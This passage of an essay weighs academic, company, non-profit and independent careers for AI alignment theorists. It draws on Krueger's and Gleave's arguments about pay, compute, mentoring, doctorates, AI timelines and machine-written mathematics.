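None of this shows whether Oesterheld or Gleave wanted to be a professor, because a graduate who never applied for faculty posts can end up in the same non-profit job as one whom 50 departments rejected. Finding out would require asking each graduate whether they applied, got an offer and accepted it.

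Some people turn universities down. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, Zellers describes rejecting all his academic offers at the end of a computer science job search. He thought OpenAI was the best place for the work he cared about, and he and his partner liked San Francisco. He hadn't expected to make this choice, which "felt like a U-turn at the time", so a survey of final-year students' career preferences would have misclassified him. His research was not in alignment theory, and a theorist might not have had as attractive an alternative.

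Other cases fall in between. In the comments on his post *AI x-risk reduction*, Krueger says that before he got his job at Cambridge, he was willing to move anywhere in the world, but would have reconsidered an academic career if he had to go below a cut-off somewhere between the top 50 and the top 100 universities. If only lower-ranked universities had made him offers and he had gone to a company, he could truthfully have said either that he had turned universities down or that he had failed to get the job he wanted.

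One reader pointed out that a tenure-track post at a top-20 university is very hard to get and that a research job at a company is probably easier. Another replied that a candidate can try for the professorship first and take the company job if she fails, since the preparation for the two differs by a postdoc at most. That is good advice for someone who works on machine learning, but a theorist would have to check that enough companies want her skills.

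### Pay, computing power and freedom

Money is a strong reason to leave academia for a company, but a much weaker reason to leave for a non-profit. The figures below come from different years and countries, and the company figure is for the best-paid researchers with doctorates, who probably aren't theorists.

| Employer | Pay per year | Who chooses the research |
|---|---|---|
| University, as a postdoc | About $62,500 to $80,000 | Often the professor with the grant |
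| University, as a professor | About $155,000 on average | Mostly the professor |
| Non-profit, as a theorist (about 2022) | $60,000 to $180,000 | The researcher, within an agreed agenda |
| AI company | Up to about $775,000 | Often managers |
| None, with a personal grant | Depends on the grant | The researcher |

The non-profit figure comes from Kosoy's advertisement for a mathematician. The mathematician could work on any open problem in Kosoy's research programme, or on a new direction if she thought it important enough, and could live almost anywhere. The money came from a fund set up by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. A theorist at a small charity has no tenure, and her salary may depend on a single donor.

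Companies have more computing power than universities. Bhalgat writes in *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* that training a single large model that handles images and text now costs more than most academic labs spend on research in a year. Bhalgat lists theory among the kinds of work that still suit universities, so a theorist gives up less than an experimenter by staying in academia.

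A researcher's freedom depends on the employer as well as the sector. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, posted in about 2024, Gleave writes that management often sets the research agenda at companies, and that non-profits often already have an agenda. Independent researchers can work on whatever they like, but they usually work alone and without a mentor. Gleave thinks that people who believe isolation won't affect them are probably fooling themselves.

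Krueger wanted the freedom to speak out and to work without a boss. He thought technology companies didn't support many forms of outspoken advocacy and were unlikely to back regulation that threatened their business.

A doctorate matters less outside universities. Kosoy asked for a record of original theorems but not a doctorate. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, an interview from his time at DeepMind, Leike said his team wanted people with a doctorate in machine learning or equivalent experience. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says people don't need a doctorate to become machine-learning researchers. Gleave agrees that many roles don't require one, but says most people who lead research at companies seem to have one.

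### Krueger's case for universities

Krueger published *AI x-risk reduction* by March 2021, shortly after he accepted the Cambridge job. He argued mainly that professors train more people, estimating that a professor could produce about ten new researchers in five years and someone in a company about three. He also thought a professor had more standing to speak in public about the dangers of AI. One reader objected that students can get mentoring from any good doctoral programme, and that the field might grow faster if people in companies did research that gave others new problems to work on.

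In September 2022, about a year into his job, Krueger was still enjoying it. He had not run short of research money, and companies seemed keen to give academics access to their models. He thought AI safety had a good chance of becoming mainstream enough within about five years to be a good career move for an academic.

His prediction may have been right for AI safety in general. Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until recently. In the same article, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares the old attitude to suspicion of someone recruiting for a religion, and calls safety a "super, super hot topic" now. But the safety faculty posts that universities have advertised rarely suit a theorist, so his prediction is a poor guide for someone writing about embedded agency.

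Krueger moved to the University of Montreal in 2024, and CIFAR's *David Krueger* records that he received one of Canada's national AI chairs in 2025. That year he also founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns for an indefinite pause in AI development. He is on leave from the university in 2026 and isn't currently taking new students, though he once gave taking students as his main reason for becoming a professor. His other reason remains more relevant, since Evitable lists its founder's credentials among its advantages over similar organisations.

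### Gleave's case for a doctorate

Gleave defends the doctorate as training, whether or not the student wants to stay in academia. He thinks AI safety is short of "research leads", people who can devise their own research programme and judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Testing an idea can take six months, but a good supervisor can often tell in one meeting that it won't work. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore learns far faster than one who has to finish each project to find out.

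Gleave adds that working without a mentor is less of a disadvantage in fields like interpretability, where experiments give quick answers. By that reasoning, theorists need supervisors more than most. They can check whether a proof works, but that doesn't show whether the definition behind it was worth studying. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week.

A supervisor can teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety only if she can judge this herself. Gleave accepts that a doctorate does very little to teach this skill, and recommends conferences and visits to AI-safety groups to make up for it. Krueger found it hard to do his graduate studies among people who didn't understand or care about the risks of AI. A student studying corrigibility under a supervisor who works on ordinary game theory would have the same difficulty.

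A hostile reader of Gleave's post argued that many doctoral programmes teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. Gleave replied that even a mediocre programme trains students in habits such as repeating experiments and reporting how uncertain the results are. This reply applies less to alignment theorists, who rarely run experiments.

### Five years in a fast-moving field

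Gleave's case depends on how soon AI changes the world. He estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years, which looks unattractive if "transformative" AI is less than five years away. If it is ten years away, the graduate would have five years left to contribute. But Gleave wrote in about 2024, so if he meant roughly 2034 and that date still holds, someone who starts a doctorate in 2026 and finishes in 2031 will have only three years to contribute.

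Krueger's argument has the same weakness. He thought academia was clearly the better choice for a new professor if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) was at least 5 to 10 years away. When a reader asked whether the range should be closer to 10 to 15 years for someone starting a doctorate, he seems to have agreed. For a student who starts in 2026, the condition is then that such AI arrives no earlier than 2036 to 2041.

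He gave a reason to plan for AI arriving late even if an early arrival is more likely. If it arrives very soon, there may be little anyone can do, so a career is more likely to make a difference with more time. A reader of his 2022 update disagreed, estimating that if the field kept growing at its current pace, people would do almost 1,000 times as much work on the problem in 20 years as in five, so each person's contribution would matter much more if time was short.

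*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* also warns that a doctorate can tie someone down for three to seven years. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* answers that students can leave whenever something better comes up, although this may upset the supervisor. That is true, but students who want to be professors have more reason to finish, because a faculty hiring committee almost certainly won't hire someone with three good papers and no degree, although a company may.

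Some people warned in 2026 that AI would make the degree itself pointless. In *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste* (Fore, 2026), Jad Tarifi, who founded an AI company, says that young people will be "throwing away" years of their lives on doctorates. He has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will improve quickly. Others have started doctorates anyway. In *Why a PhD in AI Now?* (2026), Henry describes leaving a comfortable technology job for a doctorate at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, despite a friend's warning that he might be ten years late.

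### Machine-written mathematics

Mathematicians have more specific reasons to worry, and some of those reasons also apply to alignment theorists. By May 2026, AI models had solved several open problems from Paul Erdős's well-known list, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers had tested GPT-5.5 Pro on his own research questions. In *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, Haggstrom (2026) thought the result came very close to a machine independently writing a passable doctoral dissertation.

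*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), which appeared soon afterwards, accepted that AI was producing results at the level of researchers with doctorates but judged the models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, amid accusations that it had scooped a rival team. The earlier reassurance now looks weaker, at least for the hardest clearly stated problems. It was also about experienced mathematicians, while students have to compete at the level AI has already reached.

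*Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) is the most useful account for a job-seeker. Baker, a mathematician on several editorial boards, sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics and ignore how much of it AI produced. Hiring committees have long treated a paper in a good journal as evidence of the author's ability. If journals no longer consider who did the work, committees will need another way to find out how much of it was the candidate's.

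If committees stop relying on papers in famous journals, the change could help or hurt an alignment theorist. She may have fewer of these papers than her rivals, so she has less to lose. Her job talk may count for more, which should help her, but so may her reference letters, which are often weak.

Alignment theorists also spend much of their time looking for the right definition, which may be harder to automate than a proof. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls a theorem of his that was easy to state and prove once he had the right concepts. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist. Baker agrees that finding good definitions is a large part of mathematicians' work, but he expects AI to be as creative as the best mathematicians before long. For a student who starts in 2026, this kind of work may no longer be safe from automation by 2031. Oesterheld is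 already trying to improve how models reason about questions with no checkable answer.

Computing power could become a problem for theorists too. According to Baker, OpenAI used millions of dollars' worth of it on the Navier–Stokes proof, running internal models that outsiders can't use. If the best theorems start to depend on such models, university theorists will be at the same disadvantage as experimenters.

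Baker expects universities to value good teaching and clear exposition more than before, and doubts that research ability alone will be enough for a career in mathematics. Most universities employ many mathematicians mainly because so many undergraduates take mathematics courses. The alignment theorists with the most secure academic prospects may therefore be those who can teach an established department's standard courses, whatever their thesis topics.

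One of Baker's colleagues, Josephine Yu, told him that mathematics written by machines doesn't give her the same awe or joy. An alignment theorist may care about that too, but she probably chose the subject because she wanted the problem solved. If a machine found a sound way to build a corrigible agent, she would lose a research topic but get what she was working for. People would have to check the solution before trusting it, which is a reason to keep training people who understand the subject, though not necessarily a reason for universities to hire more of them.
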